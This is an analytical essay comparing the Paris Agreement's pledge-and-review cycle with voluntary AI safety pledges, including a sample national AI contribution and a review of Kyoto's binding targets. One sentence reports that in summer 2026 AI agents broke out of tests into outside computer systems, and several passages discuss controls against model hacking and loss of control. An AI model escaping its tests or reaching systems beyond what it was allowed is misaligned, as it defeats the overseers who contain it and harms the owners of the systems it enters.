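# Climate pledges and AI governance: what carries over and what does not

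## How climate pledges work, and what has been pledged on AI

Pledge and review is a form of international agreement in which each party sets its own commitment, the others examine it, and there is no penalty for missing it. International climate policy has worked this way since the Paris Agreement of 2015. Governments write their own plans for limiting greenhouse gas emissions, report on them at fixed intervals, and write new plans every five years that should go further than the previous ones.

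Since 2023, governments and technology companies have also made promises about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Hardly any of these promises are legally binding, and few include a date or a number. Some officials, scholars and campaigners want an AI agreement modelled on the Paris Agreement. Others see the climate record as a warning and want binding rules, with penalties for staying out. A third group thinks the two problems differ too much for either lesson to carry over, for instance because emissions can be measured in tonnes and there is no agreed unit for the danger of an AI model. To follow this dispute, readers need to know what the parts of the Paris system are and what anyone has signed on AI so far.

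### From assigned targets to chosen ones

In 1992, governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. They agreed to stabilise the concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere to prevent dangerous human-induced climate change, but left for later how to divide the work among countries. As Falkner (2016) recounts in *The Paris Agreement and the new logic of international climate politics*, the negotiators had in mind the treaties that protect the ozone layer, where a general agreement came first and stricter limits followed. They also hoped that mandatory targets would limit what economists call free-riding. Because a stable climate is a public good, a country that cuts nothing still benefits from everyone else's cuts.

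The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set the first targets. It required industrialised countries to cut their emissions by an average of 5% from 1990 levels, and an annex set a figure for each: 8% for the European Union, 7% for the United States and 6% for Japan, while Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level. Developing countries had no targets. Later rounds were supposed to tighten the targets and cover more countries. But according to Falkner, the binding targets turned each later negotiation into a quarrel over how to share the burden. Governments that had struggled with one target did not want another, and Canada left the treaty. Emerging economies, whose emissions were by then rising fast, did not want limits that might slow their growth.

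A 2009 conference in Copenhagen was meant to produce Kyoto's successor. After diplomats made no progress in two weeks, a small group of leaders, including Barack Obama, Wen Jiabao of China and Manmohan Singh of India, worked out a short political text instead. Under this Copenhagen Accord, each country would write down what it was prepared to do. Industrialised countries entered emissions targets for 2020, and developing countries entered lists of actions. China, for example, pledged to cut carbon dioxide per unit of economic output by 40 to 45%, which left room for its total emissions to grow. The full conference only "took note" of the accord, and most observers thought the meeting a failure. Falkner sees the accord as the model for what came later, because for the first time the large developing countries had made offers without waiting for the rich ones to finish.

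Domestic conditions had also changed. Falkner cites a count of climate laws and policies worldwide that rose from 426 at the time of Copenhagen to 804 by the end of 2014. The price of solar modules had been falling by about 10% a year since 1980. More and more governments had policies under way that they could write into a pledge.

In December 2015, 195 countries agreed in Paris on a treaty centred on pledges that each country chose for itself. Its shared goal was to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. According to the UN climate secretariat, the plans that governments had submitted before the conference would lead to 2.7°C of warming even if every government kept all its promises. To address this gap, the treaty relied on a ratchet, the rule or expectation that each new pledge goes further than the last. Falkner thought the design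 more realistic than Kyoto's, but added that it could work only if "naming and shaming" abroad and political pressure at home really did push the pledges up.

### One turn of the Paris cycle

The cycle begins with the nationally determined contribution (NDC), the climate plan that each party writes for itself and renews every five years. Each party chooses what kind of promise to make, such as an absolute cut in emissions by a certain year, a cut in emissions per unit of economic output, or a share of renewable power. Britain's 2020 NDC promised emissions at least 68% below the 1990 level by 2030. The treaty requires each party to state its plan's base year, the gases and sectors it covers, and anything else other governments need to understand it.

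Every two years, each party then submits a progress report, officially called a biennial transparency report. It includes an inventory of what the party's economy emitted and what its forests and soils absorbed, and describes the party's progress towards its own target. Each party chooses its own indicators of progress but enters the figures in common tables, so that readers can compare countries. The first reports were due at the end of 2024, and the second are due at the end of 2026. The poorest countries and small island states may report at their discretion.

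A team of technical experts, drawn from a roster of government nominees, then reviews the report. The experts check whether the figures are complete and consistent and point out where the reporting should improve. The detailed rules that the parties adopted at Katowice in 2018 forbid them to make political judgements or to consider whether an NDC is adequate, so a country with a weak target will do very well in expert review if its reporting is excellent. Other governments can then question the country in an open session.

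Ambition comes up only at the global stocktake, a review held every five years under the Paris Agreement that compares the combined pledges with the shared temperature goal. It does not grade individual countries. The comparison is possible because the pledges, though varied, can be roughly converted into one quantity. Falkner quotes UN Environment Programme estimates of the kind such a review relies on, which put world emissions at the equivalent of 52.7 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide in 2014 and the level needed for a reasonable chance of staying below 2°C at 42 gigatonnes in 2030. Analysts work out the 2030 emissions that the pledges imply and subtract the level needed to get the gap. The first stocktake ended in Dubai in December 2023 with a call on all parties to contribute to a transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems and to a tripling of renewable capacity by 2030.

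The parties then write their next NDCs, which the stocktake is meant to inform, and the reporting starts again. Britain's new plan raised its target for cutting emissions to at least 81% by 2035.

Only some of this is legally binding. The Paris Agreement, a treaty, obliges each party to submit an NDC every five years, report on its emissions and progress, and take part in the review. It does not oblige a party to reach its target. Article 4 requires each party to prepare NDCs that it "intends to achieve" and to pursue domestic measures with that aim, which lawyers call an obligation of conduct rather than of result. The wording on the ratchet is weaker still, since the treaty says that each NDC "will" go further than the last but that parties "shall" submit one. The International Court of Justice took a stricter view in an advisory opinion of July 2025. It found that a party's discretion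 in setting its NDC is limited, and that the party must exercise due diligence both in setting the target and in pursuing it. However, advisory opinions are not binding, and the treaty requires its compliance committee to be non-adversarial and non-punitive, so a government that submits no NDC can expect questions and an offer of help.

### What AI companies have promised

AI has no counterpart to the 1992 climate convention, and its first detailed pledges came from companies. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The seven companies promised to let people inside and outside the company test new models for dangerous behaviour before release (red-teaming). They also promised to share information about risks with governments and one another, protect their model weights (the learned numbers that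 make up a model) from theft, publish reports on each model's capabilities and limits, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments applied to models more powerful than those then on the market. They had no deadlines, and nobody was assigned to collect reports on them.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went much further. Sixteen companies signed at the start, including the main American developers, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. Each pledged to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework had to name thresholds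 at which a risk would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how the company would stay below them. If the company could not do so, "in the extreme" it would not develop or deploy the model. The frameworks were due by the next summit in the series, in Paris in February 2025.

This pledge looks the most like an NDC of all the AI pledges. Each signatory chooses its own thresholds and publishes them for others to inspect, just as a government under Paris does with its target. The resemblance ends there, because a company that has published its framework has no fixed date for the next one and no duty to make it stricter. It may also withhold details if publishing them would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society.

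In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance of China, a body with close ties to the industry ministry, issued a parallel set of commitments. Seventeen companies signed, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. Zhipu was now on both lists. The companies promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about how their models work, and support research on frontier risks. Much of this matches what American companies had promised in 2023. However, the Chinese commitments do not include naming thresholds at which a company would stop.

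### What governments have signed

Governments have generally promised each other much less than AI companies have promised governments. The Bletchley Declaration, issued in November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit in Britain, had the widest reach for its time, with 28 countries and the European Union signing, including the United States and China. The signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic harm, and resolved to identify shared risks and build policies that might differ from country to country. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported that nearly 30 governments also agreed on a scientific network to monitor advances in the field. No state accepted a target or a duty to report. They may have agreed on too little to do so. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, conceded at the opening that there was no consensus on how, when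 or even whether the risks would materialise.

The summit series then moved away from safety. For the Paris meeting of February 2025, the hosts replaced "Safety" in the title with "Action". The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the Canadian Prime Minister's Office also released, puts access to AI and narrowing digital divides first among its priorities. It includes "safe" in a list of desirable qualities with "open", "inclusive" and several others. Sixty-one countries signed, including China and India, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. The United States and Britain did not sign, for nearly opposite reasons. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, while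 a British spokesperson complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance. In *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, the columnist Parmy Olson agreed with the British complaint and contrasted the statement with the Bletchley and Seoul meetings, where large companies had at least agreed to test their systems with a network of public safety institutes.

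The declaration from the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI and relied on voluntary cooperation. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, spoke there of rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

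Safety became a focus again in September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of tests and into outside computer systems. On 21 September, Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a joint declaration alongside the UN General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has three demands. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN member states should explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification (someone other than the pledging party checking that a commitment is being kept), and convene states when AI systems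 cross certain capability thresholds.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the call for global oversight of frontier AI models. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and its prime minister both signed. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), a Greek report, gives the number of countries as 22. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Nearly all the governments with a leading AI developer at home were therefore missing. The organisers deliberately did not ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to InfoCom. Stubb would like something similar to the International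 Atomic Energy Agency, but he left the form open in the hope of bringing in the United States and China.

The signatories ask things of companies, governments in general and the UN, but commit themselves to very little that an outsider could later check. The text sets no thresholds and creates no body. In his speech to the General Assembly a day later, US President Donald Trump nevertheless dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" and said that his country would reject it, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

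### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

What Trump accepted instead was an agreement with companies. On 29 September 2026 he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and has four layers. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reprints the clauses. Each company is to:

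1. run internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems;
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes what does not;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing from outside;
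4. name an independent committee of its board to receive the reports of both.

The signatories will also meet to agree on standards and best practices, and they acknowledge that it "may make sense" at some point to turn the steps into law. Much of the third layer is still undecided. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text neither establishes a common, government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method, so six companies could commission six audits that no reader could compare. The auditor checks whether a company's own controls operate as intended, but the accord sets no level of risk that those controls have to achieve. Expert reviewers under the Paris Agreement also check a country's reporting without judging its target, but they apply one set of rules to every country.

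The administration has a second arrangement with developers, which outsiders know less about. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier systems. On 9 September, AI policy advocates objected to the confidentiality of the process and asked the president to publish the framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Confidentiality is a basic defect in a pledge-and-review system, because outsiders need to read a pledge to review it.

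The newest agreement is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting Emmanuel Macron held on 9 November 2026 with about fifty participants, in Paris and by video link. Six national governments signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), citing a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office, lists the ten companies that signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also signed. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan as an endorser, but the Canadian statement does not list it. The prime ministers of Japan and Britain and the American treasury secretary attended the meeting. The United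 States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

The Paris Call is more specific than its predecessors about what each party must do. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account. Developers promise to inform the public about the capabilities, limits and known risks of their systems, to let qualified independent experts evaluate them, to build in a way to interrupt them, and to strengthen internal oversight. Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, and plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories want a common evaluation framework that covers loss of control over AI systems and malicious use in cyberattacks and in nuclear, radiological,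 biological and chemical weapons. They will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository.

That repository, if it is created, would be the first thing in AI to resemble the common tables of the Paris Agreement. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's communiqué gives no timetable for it and no sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the declaration's content but objected that it provided no regulators and nobody to follow up, and that voluntary standards in this industry had failed before.

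### The Paris cycle beside its AI counterparts

States make most climate pledges, while companies make most of the detailed AI pledges. A government that submits an NDC can tax or regulate every power station on its territory, including any built next year. A company can promise only its own conduct, so a new developer isn't covered until it chooses to join. The AI pledges also have different signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed both the White House Accord and the Paris Call. Google and Meta have signed only the Accord, Microsoft and Mistral have signed only the Call, and no Chinese developer has signed either.

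The table compares each part of the Paris system with its closest equivalent in AI governance. "Empty" means that none of the pledges above contains an equivalent, though in one case an equivalent has been proposed.

| Part of the Paris system | Nearest AI counterpart | What the counterpart lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goal: warming well below 2°C, with efforts towards 1.5°C | **Empty** | Governments have named risks in common but no level that they would jointly stay below |
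| NDC: each state's own plan, with a target | Frontier safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments, with thresholds that each company sets | States as parties; a common period |
| Progress report: every two years, in common tables | Public reports on models under the 2023 White House commitments; the Paris Call's planned repository | A schedule; for the older reports, also a common format |
| Expert review: one set of rules for all parties | External auditors under the White House Accord; independent evaluators under the Paris Call | A common body of reviewers; an agreed method |
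| Global stocktake: the sum of all pledges against the goal | **Empty** | The September 2026 call proposes only to explore an institution that could convene states at capability thresholds |
| Next NDC: every five years, further than the last | **Empty** | Companies may revise their frameworks when they like and in either direction |
| Legal duty to submit and to report | **Empty** | All the AI pledges are voluntary |
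| Compliance committee, without power to punish | **Empty** | No body has the task of asking a signatory why it has filed nothing |

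## The case for an AI agreement modelled on Paris

Supporters of a Paris-style agreement for AI think governments are not yet willing to sign a binding treaty. They would instead bring in as many countries as possible, have each one write and publish its own pledge, and expect all of them to pledge more over time.

The record so far supports their premise. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it is the only international AI instrument that can bind states, and it needs five ratifications to take effect. The rest are soft law, which has political weight but no legal force. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) reports that 18 countries and the European Union had signed the convention but that it still bound nobody in March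 2026. Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* describes the United States as open to voluntary coordination, while great powers refuse supranational constraints. That fits Trump's dismissal, at the UN, of international control.

Climate negotiators had a similar experience with Kyoto, whose binding targets never applied to the large developing countries. *The structure of the climate debate* (2016) presents pledge and review as the solution after 20 years of trying.

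An AI agreement open to every country could include the many that existing frameworks leave out. Rapporteurs of the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI wrote in the Taipei Times (2024) that 118 countries were party to no AI governance framework and that most existing efforts excluded the Global South.

### Why weak obligations might be a strength

Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former president of the American Society of International Law, defended the Paris design in an article for Project Syndicate in December 2015, the month governments adopted it. She conceded that the agreement fell "woefully short" of a traditional treaty. Its obligations were not fixed, and its compliance committee sounded to her "more like a support group than a disciplinary committee". She thought these same features gave it a good chance of working.

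She argued that by the time governments had agreed on permanent climate commitments, the problem and the technologies for dealing with it would have changed, so she preferred a process that governments keep revising. She also doubted that one set of obligations could suit 195 countries, some desperately poor and others highly developed. A government that works out its own target with its citizens can choose one it can reasonably meet.

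Slaughter then argued that competition would replace coercion, with countries trying to outdo one another instead of suing one another. Because the promises and reports are public, journalists, activists, scientists and companies could praise the leaders and help the laggards. They could also contribute directly. During the negotiations, for example, Bill Gates announced a $2 billion clean energy fund, whose investors would work with some 20 governments that had pledged to double their clean energy investment.

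Slaughter's point about time applies even more strongly to AI, though she was not writing about it. A treaty written for chatbots in early 2023 would have been little help with agents that break into other people's computer systems. The argument about competition is harder to apply to AI, because governments mostly compete to have the most capable models, and a reputation for caution is a poor substitute for those.

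Slaughter's article was also a forecast, and ten years later *The Paris Agreement Turns 10* (Kustova, Dietz and colleagues, 2025) found most of the agreement's mechanisms in place but persistent gaps in ambition, equity and outcomes. Slaughter had noted that under American law Paris was an executive agreement, which a later president could repudiate. This allowed Barack Obama to join without a two-thirds vote in the Senate and Donald Trump to leave twice.

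### Palacio's "AI Paris Agreement"

The fullest list of what an AI version would contain comes from Ana Palacio, Spain's foreign minister from 2002 to 2004. Palacio (2026), in *What AI Governance Demands*, compares AI's progress to a steep curve and society's capacity to absorb it to a gentle slope beneath. She published the essay in July, and a reprint in August carried the title *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*. Her agreement would provide:

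1. common definitions of frontier models, so that governments are talking about the same systems;
2. thresholds above which a model receives closer scrutiny;
3. mandatory reporting of incidents;
4. shared standards for evaluating models;
5. protection of model weights;
6. rules for deploying AI in sensitive sectors;
7. tests by independent experts of any system that could endanger computer networks, essential infrastructure or biological safety, or distort military decisions.

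Technical bodies would regularly review and strengthen each element, together with political bodies "capable of imposing consequences when commitments are ignored". A narrow tool in a low-risk setting would need little oversight, while a frontier model that could affect biological design or military operations would face stricter requirements and, in extreme cases, intervention.

Palacio takes voluntary commitments, mutual pressure, regular updates, reliable measurement and broad participation from the Paris Agreement. She does not think these are enough, because the United States and China each believe that falling behind in AI would leave them vulnerable, which leads to secrecy and mistrust. She argues that an AI agreement must also learn from the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, and that where political trust is weak, "it must be supplemented by testing, limits, and verification".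 Reviewers under the Paris Agreement work from a report written by the government under review, whereas nuclear inspectors visit the site and take their own measurements. Palacio admits that AI's output is hard to verify and that software spreads easily, and she does not explain what an AI inspector would measure.

She also attaches the political condition that nobody should be able to present the agreement as a European project, an American instrument or an alliance against China. Frontier countries, middle powers and developing economies would therefore all need a voice, and universities, companies and civil society should take part.

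Palacio's proposal is therefore much stricter than the Paris Agreement, which obliges its parties to report but has no independent testing and no body that can impose consequences. A government that rejects a binding treaty because it fears outside control has the same reason to reject independent testing and enforcement. In answer to the worry about innovation, Palacio says that nobody would board an aircraft or take a new drug if safety depended on the manufacturer's goodwill. That comparison doesn't support a pledge, because regulators can ground an aircraft or refuse to license a drug, and a pledge gives nobody that power. Governments could still start with pledges on the parts of her list that don't require inspectors, such as definitions, incident reports and evaluation standards, but few would let outsiders test their military systems on the basis of a pledge.

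### More modest versions

Harsh Mahaseth, Ashiv Choudhary and Aryaman Setia stay closer to the Paris Agreement. Their paper, *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement*, was accepted for an event on AI governance and liability at the National University of Singapore (NUS Law, *Accepted Papers*, 2026). They worry that separate national rules make AI governance unpredictable and create security problems, but they think a binding treaty may be unworkable because countries differ too much in interests and technical capacity.

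The paper's abstract draws on the literature on international agreements to argue that imposing goals on states does not get more of them to join, and that leaving states entirely free to set their own goals does not produce results. The paper proposes a hybrid of voluntary commitments, peer accountability and shared global goals. Governments would introduce it in phases, with technical assistance and accommodations for developing countries. The rules would be layered, with separate arrangements for separate domains. This would be useful if, for example, states could agree on how to test a model's hacking ability years before they could agree on anything about loss of control. But the hybrid depends on a shared goal against which states can judge each other's pledges, and governments have not yet agreed on one for AI.

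Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, an essay updated in February 2025, favours the Paris model because it encourages participation. Kyoto's collectively negotiated targets probably put off large polluters such as the United States, and letting each country choose its own target under Paris probably brought more of them in and reduced gridlock. The essay also acknowledges that states can free-ride by promising little, or promise something infeasible because there is no penalty for missing it. They may also hesitate to criticise others for fear of drawing attention to their own failures, which weakens the peer pressure that Slaughter relied on. China and the United States may also be less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on emissions. The remaining argument is the hope that a broad agreement would show that rivals can still cooperate.

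The same essay observes that most experts who compare the two fields want a scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, rather than a treaty. They got something similar in August 2025, when the UN General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* records. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) argue that the UN must lead and that the Dialogue should be inclusive and geared to action. If governments ever wrote national AI pledges, the Dialogue would be an obvious place to present them. The G7's voluntary reporting framework for companies that develop advanced models, in place since February 2025, is a smaller precedent for publishing promises.

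An agreement can tighten over time without relying on each state's own pledges. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines a framework convention, a treaty that starts with loosely specified obligations and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. The advantage is that a protocol can bind its members. However, the 1992 climate convention took this route, and it led to the Kyoto Protocol.

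### What poorer states would get

Poorer countries joined the Paris Agreement partly because it required little of them and partly because it set higher expectations for richer countries. The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* rests on "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that all states share the problem but owe different levels of effort. Under Article 4, developed countries should lead with economy-wide cuts in absolute emissions. The treaty only encourages developing countries to move towards such targets over time, and the poorest countries and small island states may submit plans that reflect their special circumstances.

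Along with these lighter duties, the treaty says that developing countries "shall" receive support in making and carrying out their pledges, through finance, technology transfer and capacity building (training people and setting up the offices that do the work). The stated reason is that more support will allow for higher ambition. A share of the proceeds from a UN-supervised carbon market also goes to vulnerable countries to help them adapt to climate change. Rich countries promised $100 billion a year by 2020 but, by the OECD's count, first reached that sum in 2022.

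An AI agreement would need its own incentives, since most countries have no frontier developer to restrain and some fear that limits would stop them from catching up. Infosys' *Governing AI for Humanity* notes that the UN advisory body suggested a capacity development network, a global fund and a data framework. The leaders who signed the September 2026 call want countries in every region to have scientific expertise and trusted ways to evaluate models, according to Hindustan Times. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, aims to share AI's benefits as well as reduce its risks.

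Testing skill is the easiest of these to give. Training an evaluator costs little, and every country that can test a model can contribute to the common review. Computing power is expensive, but a donor can supply it by the hour and stop if the recipient misuses it. Models are harder to give. A donor that hands over the weights of a frontier model can never take them back, and breaks Palacio's rule that developers protect weights. If it offers access over the internet instead, it keeps control, but the recipient depends on a foreign company that can cut off the service.

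Climate finance rarely faces this conflict. A solar farm in Kenya, for example, serves both Kenya's development and the donor's climate goal. Sharing a powerful AI model may help the recipient but also add to the danger that the agreement is meant to reduce. Help can also come with political conditions. Schoemaker (2026), in *The Politics of Inevitability*, argues that competing American, Chinese and UN-led models of AI governance already push low-capacity states to align with a bloc rather than shape their own future.

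### A sample national contribution

A worked example shows how far the NDC format can be adapted to AI. Arvenia is an invented middle-income country with a few big data centres and one company that trains large models. Its contribution runs for two years rather than five because AI changes quickly. It covers models trained or offered in Arvenia that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train.

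| Subject | Commitment | Indicator | Report due | Rule for strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Developers and data centres report serious AI incidents to the national cyber agency within 72 hours | Share of reports that arrive on time | 31 March each year | 48 hours from 2029 |
| Testing staff | The government opens a testing institute with 40 technical staff by December 2028 | Staff in post | 31 March each year | 80 staff by December 2030 |
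| Regional help | If partners supply 5 million chip-hours a year, the institute trains 20 evaluators a year from neighbouring countries | Evaluators trained | 31 March each year | Five more evaluators for each extra million chip-hours |
| Release | Companies release a covered model only after an independent evaluator has tested it for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | Share of releases with a published test summary | At each release | One more risk area in each new contribution |
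| Model weights | Developers protect the weights of covered models to an agreed security standard | Share of developers that pass an outside audit | 31 March each year | The next level of the standard |
| Risk limit | No developer trains or releases a model whose risk of causing a catastrophe exceeds ____ | ____ | Before each release | A lower limit in each new contribution |

An official could write the pledge on testing staff in an afternoon, because the government controls the budget and an increase from 40 staff to 80 is easy to check. The pledge on regional help is nearly as simple, and it follows a common practice in climate pledges, where developing countries offer to do more if they receive support.

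Counting incidents would make the incident line misleading, because a rise could mean more accidents or more honest reporting. Counting reports filed on time avoids this but misses any incident a company hides. Arvenia also needs other countries to define "serious" the same way. The Paris Call may help. According to Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global*, its signatories propose a common classification of failures, as well as a record, like an aircraft's black box, of an AI system's instructions, tools and intermediate decisions.

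The release line is less strict than it looks. It requires companies to test a model, but they may still sell one that does badly. Arvenia could therefore report 100% every year while its developer released something dangerous. The government would have to say what counts as a pass to close this gap. The line on weights has a more practical flaw. Because the country has only one developer, the indicator can only be 0% or 100%, and thieves would know from a published 0% which company to target.

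The risk limit comes closest to an emissions target, but Arvenia cannot fill it in because AI risk has no unit comparable to tonnes of emissions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a series of international meetings of AI scientists, offers a substitute. Developers would demonstrate to their own government that their systems will not cross certain red lines. Early-warning thresholds, based on what a model can do, would show when a system was getting close to one. Arvenia could then require its developer to stop at a threshold until the testing institute had approved the safeguards. But the scientists say they still need more consensus on the risks and the red lines. In the meantime, Arvenia would have to choose its own threshold and test, and if its neighbour chose different ones, nobody could tell which country had promised more.

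## The case for binding rules with costs for staying out

Arvenia could promise very little, miss even that, or withdraw its pledge, and no other government could penalize it. Some commentators think this lack of penalties is what went wrong with climate policy. They want binding AI rules with an exit cost, meaning what a party loses by leaving an agreement or staying out of it. Two essays and a forum reply make this case. They are opinion rather than research, but they rely on checkable claims about past treaties.

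In *After Paris*, Jared Perlo (2025), then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that governments should start work on a binding AI text now. It took 21 climate conferences to produce the Paris Agreement, which he considers a meagre pact. At the first conference, in Berlin in 1995, governments judged their earlier efforts inadequate and began working towards binding cuts, six years before the date he gives for a strong scientific consensus on the causes of warming. He concludes that disagreement about AI's risks is no reason to wait. Officials could draft clauses now, ready for when a severe risk becomes concrete. He wanted serious talks to begin at the next AI summit, but the New Delhi declaration a year later relied on voluntary cooperation.

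Josephine Schwab leads a research team at the Arcadia Impact AI Safety Governance Taskforce. When a reader who works on climate asked her on the Effective Altruism Forum what the AI community should do differently, she recommended making specific capability benchmarks legally binding, so that a model has to pass a check before deployment. She also wanted any treaty to make opting out costly, through conditions on market access or through liability. She thinks the Paris Agreement failed partly because countries could leave it without penalty.

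Savage Minds' *The Lesson for AI From Climate*, an essay of July 2026, is the gloomiest of the three. That month the UN's scientific panel on AI published its preliminary report, and delegates met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The essay compares these efforts with the climate panel, which first reported in 1990. Global emissions have risen by more than half since then. The essay argues that evidence changes nothing unless someone with power acts on it. It says that companies could restrain themselves but will not give up their place in a race, that campaigners want restraint but cannot impose it, and that governments could impose it but none wants to go first. It proposes that new people run for office and take control of governments within a decade.

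A decade is a long time for a problem that the essay itself describes as having shorter timelines than climate change. The new governments would still have to reach an agreement with one another, and the essay does not specify what they should agree on. Treaties that had binding rules are better guides for that agreement.

### What happened to Kyoto's binding targets

The Kyoto Protocol was a binding treaty with numerical targets and a penalty for missing them, which is much of what critics of the Paris Agreement ask for. If a country emitted more than its allowance in the first period, from 2008 to 2012, the compliance committee would deduct 1.3 times the excess from its next allowance. The country would also have to submit a compliance plan and, according to the UNFCCC, could not sell emissions permits until the committee reinstated it.

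A country that overshot by 100 million tonnes would owe 130 million tonnes in the next period. But governments still had to negotiate that period's allowances, so the country could hold out for a larger one. Because it could also refuse to accept a target at all, as Japan and Russia did, the penalty could deter only a government that intended to stay.

Canada gave formal notice on 15 December 2011 that it was withdrawing from the Kyoto Protocol, and its withdrawal took effect exactly a year later, according to the United Nations' *Canada* (2011). That was 16 days before the end of the protocol's first period. Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, put the cost of meeting the country's obligations at $13.6 billion, according to Physics Today's *Canada to withdraw from Kyoto Protocol* (2011). He also told parliament that the treaty would not work because it committed neither the United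 States nor China to any cuts, as IISD (2011) reported. Christiana Figueres, then the UN's climate chief, responded that Canada still had a legal obligation under the 1992 convention to reduce its emissions, according to UN News' *Canada’s withdrawal from Kyoto Protocol regrettable*, but that obligation did not specify by how much.

The United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997, months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would bind the United States without also binding developing countries. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never submitted it for ratification, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Perlo blames negotiators who misjudged what American politics would accept. His own example weakens his advice to start early, because governments went from Berlin to a binding text in two years and the largest emitter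 at the time still stayed out.

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* that all 36 countries that took part in full complied. Only nine emitted more than they had committed to, and they complied by using the treaty's flexibility mechanisms, which let a country buy emissions units from abroad. The nine were mostly small and rich, such as Denmark, Norway and Switzerland, but they also included Japan and Spain. Perlo also writes that many countries fell short of their Kyoto targets, which these final figures do not support.

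Together, the parties beat their combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. Most of that took no effort. Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion tonnes to "hot air", the surplus that Russia and other former communist countries held because their economies had collapsed after 1990, Kyoto's base year. If the United States and Canada had taken part, the margin would have been a billion tonnes smaller. On these figures, the parties would still have met the target without the hot air or with the two countries included, but with both changes they would have missed it by about 0.8 billion tonnes a year.

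The countries that accepted binding targets and stayed in the treaty met them. This is weaker evidence than it seems that legal obligation made them comply, because a country that expected its target to be expensive could avoid it, and two did. An AI treaty with strict limits could have the same perfect record if the states with the leading developers stayed out.

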